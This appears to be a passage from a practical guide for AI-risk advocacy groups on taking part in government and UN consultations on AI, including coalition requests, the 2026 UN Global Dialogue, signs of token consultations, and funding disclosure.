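The partners who would make an AI-risk coalition more diverse often think that AI-risk groups distract governments. Connected by Data, which wants communities to have a say in how AI is governed, responded to the British government's 2023 white paper on AI. It warned the government not to neglect near-term harms and benefits because of "an overfocus on remote and extreme risks". It also asked for rules that affected communities help to design, and for regulators with enough money and legal power to enforce them.

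This is an objection to how officials divide their attention, and an organisation could hold it while believing that extreme risks are real. Attention is scarce, so the worry is reasonable. It has less force where one measure serves both purposes. A coalition could agree on a request such as this:

> Companies that develop or deploy AI must report serious incidents to a regulator with the staff and legal powers to investigate them.

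Connected by Data would get a stronger regulator, and an AI-risk group would get a duty that applies to developers. But the AI-risk group would have to let present harms come first in the text, accept spending on regulators that mostly deal with ordinary uses of AI, and give the public a real part in setting priorities, even though the public might rank extinction below jobs or fraud. Connected by Data would have to accept duties for models that have not yet harmed anyone, including those that companies only test internally, and let the regulator spend some of its limited budget on them.

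Coalition partners may find it harder to trust each other than to agree on wording. During the drafting of the EU's code of practice, discrimination was removed from the list of risks that developers must always assess, while loss of control stayed on it. Nobody has shown that AI-risk groups caused this, but a rights organisation could fairly ask what those groups would do if officials again offered to keep one risk and drop the other. Partners should agree beforehand whether any of them may accept part of the joint request without the rest.

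Some positions won't fit into a joint text. A group that wants to halt frontier development can't expect Connected by Data to sign that demand, and a vague sentence about "responsible progress" would help neither of them. They can sign a joint page on incident reporting and send their other requests separately. Each should tell the other what it plans to submit, so that both know about any contradictions before officials notice them.

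### Software that sorts submissions

Officials need a lot of help to read the responses to a large consultation closely. A post by Sobieski (2025) quotes the British government as saying that it runs 700 to 800 consultations a year and that 30,000 responses occupy about 25 analysts for three months. If the analysts work full time, they have a little over 20 minutes per response, including the time to write the report.

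Changing a few words in a template doesn't make it a separate submission, because simple software can find repeated text. The EPA has long used plagiarism-detection software to find nearly identical comments. According to Brookings, it then publishes one representative comment and states how many people sent it. Similarly, when Tran and colleagues prepared their collection of comments on AI, they discarded pairs whose text was more than 90% alike. In one pair, the two letters about AI and copyright were almost the same, except that one writer was an artist in the animation industry and the other owned a small business with clients in entertainment.

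Newer tools sort responses by meaning, so two letters with no sentence in common can end up under the same theme. The British government has been developing one called Consult, which uses AI to extract themes and shows them to policymakers on a dashboard. Officials may learn that 4,000 people raised copyright without reading more than a few of the letters. For an AI-risk group, the greater danger is that an unusual argument is grouped under a broad theme such as "safety concerns" and overlooked. The group can reduce that risk by giving each argument its own heading, stating the request in the first sentence beneath it and, if the rules allow, sending a short version directly to the responsible official.

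Language models have also made it easy to write thousands of letters that all look different. Even before these models, in 2017, companies sent the FCC millions of comments on net neutrality under the names of real people who had not written them. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) warned that language models could make such abuse easier, because public comment processes are open to text from anyone. A program that searches for copied wording will miss letters that a model has worded differently. Sorting by theme would group them, but it can't show whether a real person supports each one.

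Distinct wording used to be fairly good evidence that someone had spent time on a letter. Now that a model can produce it in seconds, officials have reason to discount large numbers of letters even when every sender is real. According to the same 2023 paper, checks against fake comments could also deter genuine respondents. Evidence that is harder to invent, such as a named organisation's consent, a first-hand account with details officials can check, or a respondent's willingness to take questions, should count for more. Supporters can still use a model to correct their English, but the experience they describe has to be their own. AI-generated comments also tend to be more general than people's, so a supporter who lets the model supply the content loses the main advantage of writing personally.

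An AI-risk group that filled a consultation with machine-written letters would badly damage its reputation if anyone found out, given what it campaigns about. If it wants to show that many people agree, it can attach a list of supporters to its own submission and explain how it confirmed their names. In the transport consultation, such a list would not have changed the official percentages, but those percentages did not decide the outcome on the poultry exemption or the rule on sea journeys.

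## Contributing to UN processes on AI

UN officials mostly can't act on a good suggestion themselves, as a government department consulting on AI usually can, because the decisions belong to 193 member states. Diplomats negotiate the text of a General Assembly resolution, and an outside group can get wording into the negotiations only if a mission (a country's permanent delegation to the UN) puts it forward. When the states want consensus, a single government that dislikes a phrase can often get it softened.

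Outside groups can send their views, but the ambassadors who co-chair a process, or the officials who support them, condense the submissions for everyone else and so decide how much of each is passed on. Organisations usually need accreditation to attend and have to request a speaking slot in advance. The outcome may be a non-binding summary written by the co-chairs, so a group can get its main point into the final document without any government having agreed to do anything.

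### From an advisory body to a Global Dialogue

The UN's main forum on AI took about three years to create. In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which published an interim report that December and invited responses. In *Responsible AI Governance*, Ramchurn, Stein and Yazdanpanah asked for investment in infrastructure, better public understanding of AI, and rules grounded in human rights law. According to IISD, the advisory body later recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue between governments.

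Member states took up both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy that they adopted in September 2024. Komaitis (2024), writing for Australia's internet domain administrator, reviewed 178 of the submissions to the Compact's own consultation. The Future of Life Institute brought together 41 people from 25 organisations, including companies and universities, to write one of the submissions. They listed separate actions for the UN, regulators, independent third parties and developers, so each could see what the group wanted from them.

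The UN then asked how the two new bodies should work. AI Policy Lab's *Submission to the United Nations* (February 2025) is one of the replies. On 26 August, the General Assembly adopted by consensus resolution 79/325, which created both bodies and gave the Dialogue seven themes. An AI-risk group that first noticed the Dialogue in 2026 had missed three rounds of input in which it could have tried to influence the forum's existence, powers and agenda.

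The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the launch announcement carried by IT-Online. The panel is led by the journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who helped chair the drafting of the EU's code of practice. In its preliminary report, published a week before the Dialogue, the panel warned that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel must present its findings at every Dialogue, so an AI-risk group with good research has a way into the discussion without needing a sympathetic diplomat.

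### The call for inputs

The President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, to co-chair the first Dialogue. According to *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), by the South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, the co-chairs asked on 18 March 2026 for views on the Dialogue's themes, structure and preparation. They held an informal consultation the same day, at which groups could speak. By then diplomats had been discussing the two bodies with experts, companies and campaigners for weeks.

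The written form had nine main questions, each with a limit of 300 words:

- What outcomes would make the first Dialogue a success?
- Which of the seven themes, up to four, are most urgent?
- Which issues do the themes leave out?
- How can the Dialogue advance international cooperation?
- Which existing initiatives should it build on?
- How should stakeholders contribute, and in what format?
- Whose views do global discussions neglect?
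- Which new formats would make the meeting livelier?
- Which policies or practices already work?

Five of these concern the Dialogue itself. A group that wanted to argue for testing frontier models had to do so in its answers to questions about success, urgency or existing practice.

The co-chairs were also still changing the agenda. CCG and GNI (2026), an Indian research centre and an international network on digital rights, pointed out in their submission that the co-chairs had released a draft note on themes after the form. Respondents were choosing among seven themes while the co-chairs grouped them into four clusters:

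| Cluster | Themes from the resolution |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity-building; open-source software, data and models |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe systems; compatibility between countries' rules |
| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

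The co-chairs kept all seven themes but grouped them awkwardly for anyone worried about loss of control over AI. They put safety in a cluster with compatibility between rules, and human oversight in the cluster on human rights. A group with one representative would have had to choose between the two clusters or argue the same point in both.

Officials received more than 1,500 submissions, which would have totalled about four million words if every respondent had used the full word limit. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society organisations sent more than any other kind of respondent. By contrast, individuals and companies tend to dominate AI consultations in rich countries.

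According to the UN's launch announcement, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, whereas most other groups put safety first. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July. Officials can get most of these findings by counting, so a respondent's choice of themes on the form may have mattered more than the 300 words explaining it. "Safety" can also mean protection from fraud or harmful chatbots, and the ranking doesn't show how many respondents were thinking of catastrophic risk.

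Many respondents asked for more of what they supply. The OECD (2026), which does its own work on AI policy, emphasised compatibility between approaches. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, wanted companies to take part "on equal footing with governments". Davies (2026), writing for Connected by Data and its partners in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, said the Dialogue should draw on the public's wish to take part. They may all be right, but officials who read many such answers will have learned to discount them.

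### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. Estimates of attendance vary widely. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a figure above 4,200. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the co-chairs gave a figure of 2,200 the day after the meeting. Some of the higher figures may be registrations. By any of these counts, most attendees could not have spoken in a plenary.

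The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* set aside two hours of plenary for governments and one for other stakeholders on the first day. Groups outside government needed accreditation, and nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity. The first two clusters met at the same time, which was another difficulty for small delegations. Speakers in cluster discussions had to sign up beforehand.

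A few outsiders had much better access. The co-chairs had invited governments and senior people from other organisations to apply by 28 May to co-chair a thematic discussion. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups, helped to lead the discussion on safety. She later used that role to press for action in the business magazine *Fortune* (Finlay, 2026, *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*). Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, a digital rights network, gave a keynote in the closing plenary. Both came from established organisations, so a new AI-risk group couldn't easily get the same access.

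Governments' statements show the obstacles a group faces. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compared them and found no mention of human rights in those of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their approach on human rights law. Governments also said very little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace and security. The recurring theme was universal access to the technology and the ability to govern it.

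### Comparing submissions with the co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw four areas of emerging agreement, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

1. AI holds promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries benefit, so they need investment and cooperation.
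3. Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring countries together.

Safety has no area of its own, although most groups other than governments had ranked it first. The co-chairs came closest to it with the condition that countries weigh opportunities against risks.

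The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank with a programme on advanced AI, answered every question on the form. Its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* proposed measuring the "autonomy gap", the difference between how much independence the law allows an AI system and how much it has in practice. CFG wanted the summary to commit governments to an expert group on audit methods, a public registry of national findings, and reports to existing UN agencies.

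The Future of Life Institute's submission is less directly comparable because it was for the Compact. The third set of requests in the table comes from five civil society coalitions, whose joint assessment after the meeting listed what they wanted the summary to contain (Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026)).

| Request | Nearest match in the four areas |
|---|---|
| **CFG:** use the UN as a universal forum | Present |
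| **CFG:** common methods for auditing AI | General support for compatible approaches |
| **CFG:** govern the concentration of computing power in a few firms | Computing power mentioned only as a gap between countries |
| **CFG:** human oversight and governed levels of autonomy | None |
| **CFG:** expert group, registry and regular reports | None |
| **Future of Life Institute:** shared prosperity | Present |
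| **Future of Life Institute:** transparency and accountability | None |
| **Coalitions:** capacity that goes beyond access | Present, in similar words |
| **Coalitions:** checks on human rights before harm occurs | Human rights present, but no specific checks |
| **Coalitions:** a precautionary approach as the baseline | Only the weighing of opportunities against risks |
| **Coalitions:** bans on some uses of AI | None |

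The requests with a clear match are general, and nearly all the missing ones would have required someone to act. In the row on computing power, the shared term also hides a disagreement. CFG was worried that a handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips, while the co-chairs wrote about countries that don't have enough of them.

The matches are weak evidence of influence, because the General Assembly had already put capacity-building, human rights and compatible rules into the resolution months before anyone filled in the form. The gaps are also hard to interpret, because the four areas cover only what the co-chairs thought people broadly agreed on. The rest of the summary describes the discussions and the remaining work, so a request missing from the four areas may still appear there as something some participants wanted. Its absence from the four areas suggests that governments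 disagreed about it or didn't take it up, but is not evidence of how well its supporters argued.

The summary includes child protection, even though none of the seven themes mentions children. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, also identifies it as a theme that stood out. At the opening, Guterres had called for putting children's safety first, and the G7 group of rich democracies made commitments on it that summer. So a subject can gain prominence within a few months if it is narrow, few governments object and senior people raise it in several places at once. Rapid reporting of serious AI incidents might have similar appeal, unlike a ban on superintelligence.

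CFG's submission also has some practical lessons. Five of its nine answers mention CFG's own tracker of how the EU enforces its digital laws. CFG makes well over a dozen proposals, from citizens' assemblies to checks built into computer chips, so an official has to guess which one matters most, as with Good Ancestors' eight recommendations on consumer law. In the version on its website, CFG writes that the Dialogue "should produce a single global regulatory text", but in the next sentence rejects harmonising every rule as neither realistic nor desirable. The first sentence is almost certainly missing a "not", perhaps because of later editing. If the submitted text had the same error, an official could have recorded CFG as wanting the opposite of what it meant.

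### What rights groups and Global South coalitions wanted

Some coalitions wanted firmer results than the co-chairs could deliver. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for agreed definitions of "red lines", meaning uses of AI that no one should permit. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) wanted to apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities used in climate negotiations, under which rich countries carry more of the burden. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) said success would require an agenda grounded in international law, real participation by non-governmental groups, and coordination with existing UN work on human rights.

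In their joint assessment, the five coalitions praised the co-chairs' leadership but found that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that groups had few chances to talk directly with governments. They asked for help with visas, a way for people who don't get to speak to contribute, and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, evidently because speakers had found out late what they were supposed to do.

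AI-risk groups share more concerns with these coalitions than they might expect. The coalitions' list of uses to ban or suspend included AI that meaningfully increases the threat from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and systems that choose targets without meaningful human control. Participants at a follow-up meeting that the Global Network Initiative helped to organise discussed a "principle of controllability". An AI-risk group could sign a request for red lines without persuading anyone about superintelligence, though the list it endorsed would also cover mass surveillance and social scoring.

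Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, give the most critical assessment. They welcome the range of respondents and praise the co-chairs for asking what value the Dialogue could add. But they argue that the UN treats more access to AI as good in itself, without asking who profits. They also found that the Dialogue and the panel rarely identified the companies or governments responsible for the harms under discussion, and largely left out warfare and domestic surveillance. They think there is already plenty of evidence of harm, and that another forum for discussing it adds little unless somebody acts.

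### Is UN work worth the time?

The best argument for taking part is that every country belongs to the UN. Most governments have no seat in the G7 and no frontier AI developer to regulate, but they will buy AI systems, suffer from accidents and vote on any future global rules. If they hear about severe risk only from companies or the US government, they may conclude that safety rules are meant to keep them from catching up. Ideas can also gain acceptance at the UN over time. The scientific panel went from a recommendation to a working body in about two years, and it may prove more useful for reducing severe risk than the Dialogue.

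On the other side, a few companies and the governments that host them will make most of the decisions that affect frontier AI in the next few years. Aneja and Gupta note that the United States took little or no part in the Geneva meeting, and it opposes new oversight bodies in the G20 too. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the G7 discussed incident sharing and supply chain security that same summer. The UN can't enforce anything the Dialogue produces. The Center on International Cooperation points out that the forum's breadth makes it legitimate but also makes it hard for countries to agree on more than the minimum they all accept.

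Most small AI-risk groups should follow the second argument in deciding how to spend the bulk of their time. A British group can do more with a week on the Manchester Compact than with a week on a UN form. But the form allows at most 2,700 words, and a group can adapt most of them from existing texts in a day or two. More effort makes sense for groups with staff in Geneva or New York and for those in countries whose governments few others are lobbying. It also makes sense when governments are creating a body or reviewing its mandate. The next such occasion is September 2027, when governments review the Global Digital Compact.

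### Preparing for the New York session

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The new co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, as input to the September review. This is harder than the task of their predecessors, López and Tammsaar, who could write down what they thought people agreed on. Because the new co-chairs need the governments' consent, missions matter more this time and the written form probably matters less.

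A group should start with the statements that governments made in Geneva, which are public, and look for two or three missions that have already said something close to its request. Diplomats at small missions often cover many subjects at once and have little time for a long paper. A page with one sentence they could read out is more useful, and it helps if the sentence serves their own priorities. Since governments put capacity-building first, an AI-risk group could suggest this:

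> Capacity-building on AI should include the ability of every government to test AI systems and to investigate serious incidents.

This already has some support. *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a report for China's state news agency, says that Song Haitao, a member of the scientific panel, told the meeting that developing countries lack the capacity for technical assessment, safety audits and standard-setting. But he also recommended open-source AI as a good route for them, and the resolution lists open models as a theme. A group that wants to restrict the release of model weights will find few allies here and should probably leave that request out. The suggested sentence also doesn't address access to models, which a government needs from the developer even if it has the capacity to test them.

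Regional work can help a group reach governments it could not reach alone. KAS's *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times* describes closed workshops in which experts from Europe, Canada, Latin America and the Caribbean looked for ways to contribute to the Dialogue. Outsiders need an invitation to such meetings, so working through a local organisation that already attends is easier. A regional partner can also say whether a proposal will sound like help or an attempt to hold its country back.

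Organisations can also hold side events, of which there were 24 in Geneva. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Swiss organisation with roots in effective altruism, held one with Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, whose dean spoke about the need for scientific cooperation. Having a Chinese university as co-host makes an event on AI risk harder to dismiss as a Western concern. But organisers get no say over the official text, and they can easily end up with an audience that already agrees with them. A side event is worth the expense mainly if diplomats from the chosen missions have promised to come.

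The new co-chairs' timetable could be tight. In 2026 the call for written inputs came 110 days before the meeting, and the deadline for applying to co-chair a discussion came 39 days before. The same intervals would give these dates:

| Date | Step | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Co-chairs plan their consultations | One page for two or three missions |
| About 13 January 2027 (estimate) | Call for written inputs | Short answers, with one main request |
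| About 25 March (estimate) | Deadline to co-chair a discussion | A senior candidate with relevant expertise |
| 3–4 May | Second Dialogue | Accreditation, speaking requests and US visas |
| September | Review of the Global Digital Compact | Proposed wording for sympathetic governments |

The co-chairs may well choose other dates or drop the form altogether, so a group should sign up for the UN's updates.

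Follow-up can begin the day after the meeting. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes a day of discussions among 180 people in Geneva on 8 July 2026. The co-chairs, López and Tammsaar, spoke there, and the participants split into four groups that matched the official clusters, which made their conclusions easy to compare with the official ones. The five coalitions published their joint assessment three weeks later, more than five weeks before the co-chairs released their summary. The assessment may not have changed the summary, but it came out while the co-chairs could still edit it.

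## Avoiding token participation and checking results

More than 1,500 respondents answered the UN's call for inputs, and few of them can know whether their answer made a difference. Sometimes a consultation is a token one, in which officials ask for views only to look as if they are listening, and no submission has a realistic chance of changing the outcome. A group can also waste a genuine consultation by making a submission mainly so that it can say it took part. A group can fix its own failures more easily than it can influence officials who have already decided, since it can do little about them except notice early and spend less time on them.

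### Signs that officials have already decided

In its consultation principles, the UK government tells departments not to consult "for the sake of it" or to ask about issues on which they "already have a final view". Outsiders can't see whether officials have already decided, but they can look for signs of it.

| Sign | How much it suggests |
|---|---|
| A minister has announced the decision, or the budget already pays for it | A lot, unless details are still open |
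| The final text is due days after the deadline | A lot |
| The questions cover only the benefits of a policy, or only how to carry it out | A fair amount about the main decision, little about details |
| The same body gave no account of changes after its last consultation | Some |
| Officials don't promise to publish a response | Little, since this is normal for requests for information |
| The window is very short | Little on its own |

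The European Commission's consultation on seasonal clock changes shows that a consultation with a short window can still influence what officials propose. In 2018 the Commission gave people six weeks in the middle of summer to reply, half its own minimum, and published no consultation strategy. It received 4.6 million responses, of which 84% favoured ending the changes, and within a month it had proposed a law to end them. The European Court of Auditors' review *‘Have your say!’* (2019) criticises the Commission for relying too much on the responses. Fewer than 1% of EU citizens had taken part, 70% of the replies came from Germany, and officials had not properly assessed the options. The consultation probably had so much effect because the Commission's president liked the answer. National governments then failed to agree on the law.

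If officials publish a list of what they changed and what they rejected after a consultation, that is a good sign for the next one. After consulting on its guidance for rape cases, the Crown Prosecution Service in England and Wales set out the changes it had made and the feedback it had considered but not acted on.

In many consultations, officials have already made the main decision but are still open to changing the details. The British government, for example, had promised to end live exports for slaughter before it consulted on animal transport, but it loosened two of its proposed journey limits after the consultation. It therefore makes sense to check whether officials could still grant each request in a submission.

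### How the public sees consultations

The auditors reviewed 26 Commission consultations held between 2016 and 2018. They sent a survey to 16,007 participants and received 2,224 replies.

| Survey question | Share |
|---|---|
| Satisfied with the time allowed | 79% |
| Satisfied or rather satisfied with the process overall | 65.5% |
| Satisfied with the factual summary of responses | 41% |
| Satisfied with the fuller report on the results | 38% |
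| Agreed that the Commission takes account of citizens' opinions | 33% |

Most respondents were content with how the Commission asked for their views, but far fewer with what it told them afterwards. The Commission published a factual summary for 20 of the 26 consultations, on average six months after they closed. The fuller reports, which should explain what officials used and why they rejected the rest, took nine months on average. Many people said they had received no feedback or didn't know where to look for it. One German respondent wrote that the exercise gave "the impression of being a token survey".

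Only about 14% of those surveyed replied, and they may have been unusually pleased or annoyed. The auditors judged the consultations satisfactory overall, and 24 of the 26 stayed open for the recommended twelve weeks. A public body can evidently follow good procedure and still leave most respondents doubting that it listened. Of the 17 consultations that led to a proposed law, the auditors praised four in which the Commission clearly linked the responses to its proposal. In three others, it wrote only a few descriptive paragraphs.

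The general public is similarly sceptical. The OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in 33 member countries. On average, 32% of people thought it likely that their government would adopt the opinions expressed in a consultation. A larger share, 39%, thought that taking part in a consultation had a moderate or significant effect on what government does, compared with 68% for voting. The 32% figure has hardly changed since the previous survey in 2023, when it was just under a third, according to the OECD's *Trust in Government on complex policy issues* (2024).

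These are expectations, mostly from people with no recent experience, since only 8% had taken part in a consultation in the past year. A government also can't adopt conflicting opinions, so 32% may not be too pessimistic. In *New Survey Exposes the UK’s Consultation Gap*, the Consultation Institute, a British body that advises public authorities, treats the OECD's findings and the legal duty of conscientious consideration as two views of the same failure. This goes too far, because officials can weigh a response carefully and still reject it. But the institute is right to advise public bodies to show specifically how the responses changed or confirmed the decision.

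Although neither survey measures influence, both are useful to a group that asks its supporters to write, because most of those supporters will never hear back from officials and may not write again. The group can tell supporters beforehand that most of them won't get a reply, and the group can then send them the result.

### Signs that a group is writing for show

Podar's complaint about people in policy who confuse movement with progress applies well to submissions. In Podar's example, campaigners asked for a youth council and got one, but they made the mistake of not asking for it to have any power, such as a right to see draft laws or to get a reply from ministers.

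AI-risk groups can easily make the same mistake. Podar noticed that hardly anyone writing on AI governance discusses what should happen after an audit finds a problem with a model. Suppose a government accepts a request for independent audits, and an auditor reports that a model helps users make weapons. If the submission didn't say who may delay the release, and on what grounds, the developer can publish the report and still release the model.

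Before sending a submission, a group can look for these signs in its own work:

- No public body has the power to carry out the main recommendation.
- Officials could accept every request without anyone having to act differently.
- The text would fit any AI consultation in any country.
- Someone has drafted the social media post, but nobody has set a date to check the result.
- Staff report the number of submissions to funders and say nothing about outcomes.

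Funders share the blame for the last of these, because groups will make more submissions if funders count them. Funders could instead ask each group to describe one request that failed and what the group learned from it.

### Does taking part make an empty process look legitimate?

When a minister announces that 300 organisations took part in a consultation, any that objected to the whole exercise have still helped make it look credible. Critics of token consultations therefore argue that groups should stay away. The usual reply is that officials will then base their summary only on the other groups' submissions.

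Canadian organisations faced this choice in October 2025, when their government allowed thirty days for comments on its AI strategy and called the exercise a "national sprint". More than 160 organisations and experts signed an open letter of protest. They asked ministers to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026 and appoint a more representative task force, according to the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*. They also wanted a new survey to replace one they considered deeply biased, according to the Centre for Free Expression, which signed the letter.

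The signatories refused to validate the consultation and called it a "facade for manufacturing consent for a harmful preordained agenda", according to Citizen Lab (2025), a Canadian research group whose director also signed. In January 2026 campaigners opened their own People's Consultation on AI. ICLMG, a coalition of civil liberties groups, also complained in *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI* that AI was assessing responses to the official consultation in place of public officials. The government had evidently not waited until February to start working through those responses.

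The signatories had good reason to think that an ordinary reply would achieve little, although the thirty-day window and slanted questions don't prove that ministers had already decided. The letter had 160 names on it, so the government could not mistake the refusal for a lack of interest. The signatories also offered people another way to contribute, but officials have no duty to read the results.

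A small AI-risk group is in a different position, because if it silently stays away, the minister announces 299 organisations instead of 300 and nobody notices. Companies won't join a boycott, so the share of replies that favour faster development goes up. In US rulemaking, staying away can also weaken a later legal challenge, because courts often refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised during the comment period. The legitimacy argument is therefore weak for one small group acting alone, but much stronger for a coalition or for a well-known organisation whose participation the government wants to advertise.

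### Short answers, objections and refusals

A group can also take part in a consultation while objecting to how it is run. It might open with two sentences saying that nine days were too few to consult its members, then make its one best point. Officials may leave the objection out of their summary, so the group should publish its own copy of the submission.

This works best as a very short submission, which suits consultations where the main decision is fixed but a detail is still open. A UK government paper on improving consultations, which draws on research interviews, recommends concise responses with the key messages immediately visible and supporting material in an annex. It also recommends searchable files, since scanned documents limit what civil servants can do with them. Writing one page and attaching an existing paper as the annex might take three hours.

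A public objection to the process takes more work, because it needs other signatories and has to make demands that a minister could meet. The Canadian letter's demands for a date, a new task force and a new survey were all within the ministers' power. An AI-risk group would also have to decide whether it could sign the rest of such a letter, which may cover present harms at length without mentioning loss of control.

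The easiest course is to abstain and explain why. For example, the group can send the responsible official a short email saying that it won't reply because the final text is due four days after the deadline, but that it would gladly comment on the guidance that follows. This keeps the contact open and gives an official who privately agrees something to show a superior.

### Accusations of capture

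Officials also judge a submission by what they have heard about its authors. In 2023 several British publications accused effective altruists of taking over AI policy or politics more widely. Tiratelli (2023) made this accusation in April in *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up*, published by the left-wing site Novara Media. In December, spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) said that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" with the help of Silicon Valley money. The libertarian magazine rarely agrees with Novara, so the suspicion wasn't confined to one political camp.

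The most detailed case came from The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit that investigated the Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of Britain's AI Security Institute. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) gives the non-profit's findings. One concerned Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the taskforce, and Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder linked to effective altruism. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Christiano worked at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a home with Open Philanthropy's executive director. The Citizens also listed ties to industry. For example, two founders of DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had invested in a company co-founded by Matt Clifford, who represented the prime minister in preparing the AI Safety Summit.

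These findings show who knew and funded whom, but not that the taskforce decided anything differently as a result. The critics have the same difficulty proving influence as a group that claims credit for a new clause. A reader of the same list could also conclude that Google had captured the taskforce. But conflicts of interest matter even when nobody can prove they had an effect, and the official reply was thin. The taskforce promised in its first progress report that appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts, and its chair was responsible for dealing with his own. The department did not respond when The Citizens asked what the policy meant in practice.

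There was a similar dispute in Washington. A Politico investigation, summarised by Fortune (2023), reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies now. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later made similar claims about the Horizon Institute, which places such fellows.

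In an Effective Altruism Forum thread about the story, *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, the poster thought the journalists were hinting at "shadowy tendrils" reaching into government, but one commenter thought it was fair to ask whether funders' strategy of seeking influence inside AI companies creates problems. Another possible defence is that before 2023 few other funders paid for work on severe AI risk, so any government that wanted expertise on it would have ended up with people who had taken this money. That is probably true, but it is also a good reason to disclose the money, since officials will then hear from the same funder's grantees through several routes.

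### Disclosure that stands up to a journalist

Naming only the immediate funder may not be enough. In 2023 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a new think tank, got its money from Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI governance, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. An official who saw only Rethink Priorities named would not have learned that several other respondents depended on the same couple. A group funded this way should name the original donor as well as the intermediary.

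A respondent should tell officials if its funder pays for a fellow in the office that will read the submission, and if other respondents helped write the submission or used the same template. Listing every submission and every large grant on a public page lets journalists check all this without having to uncover it themselves.

Disclosure won't prevent criticism. Open Philanthropy published Christiano's two connections in 2017, when it announced the OpenAI grant. The Citizens still raised them six years later, but nobody could fairly say that Open Philanthropy had hidden them.

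Exaggerating evidence may do more lasting harm than having an awkward funder, because officials can check the evidence and will remember the exaggeration. Podar complained that a lot of policy research reads as if it were written to push a narrative rather than inform people. An AI-risk group does this if it writes "experts agree" about a survey in which they were deeply divided, or presents a result from a contrived laboratory test as something a model does in ordinary use. If the group finds such a mistake after the deadline, it should send a correction even if nobody else has noticed.

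Groups exaggerate their influence too. A group may tell donors that it "secured" a new safety institute when a dozen organisations had asked for one and two allied governments already had their own. Some of the officials who set up the institute will read the claim in the group's annual report, and they may trust the group less because they know it is exaggerated.

### Following up a submission

A careful follow-up guards against these exaggerations and helps the group decide whether to write again. It has five steps:

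1. **Log each request before sending it.** Write it in one sentence, with the clause it concerns, who could grant it, and a guess at the chance that the submission will make the difference.
2. **Compare the draft with the final text.** Include the clauses that stayed the same, because the group may have been defending one of them.
3. **Ask officials what they used.** Also read the other submissions and earlier speeches to see who else wanted the change.
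4. **Grade the evidence of influence.** Someone who didn't write the submission should do this.
5. **Decide whether to repeat it.** Compare the result with the hours spent.

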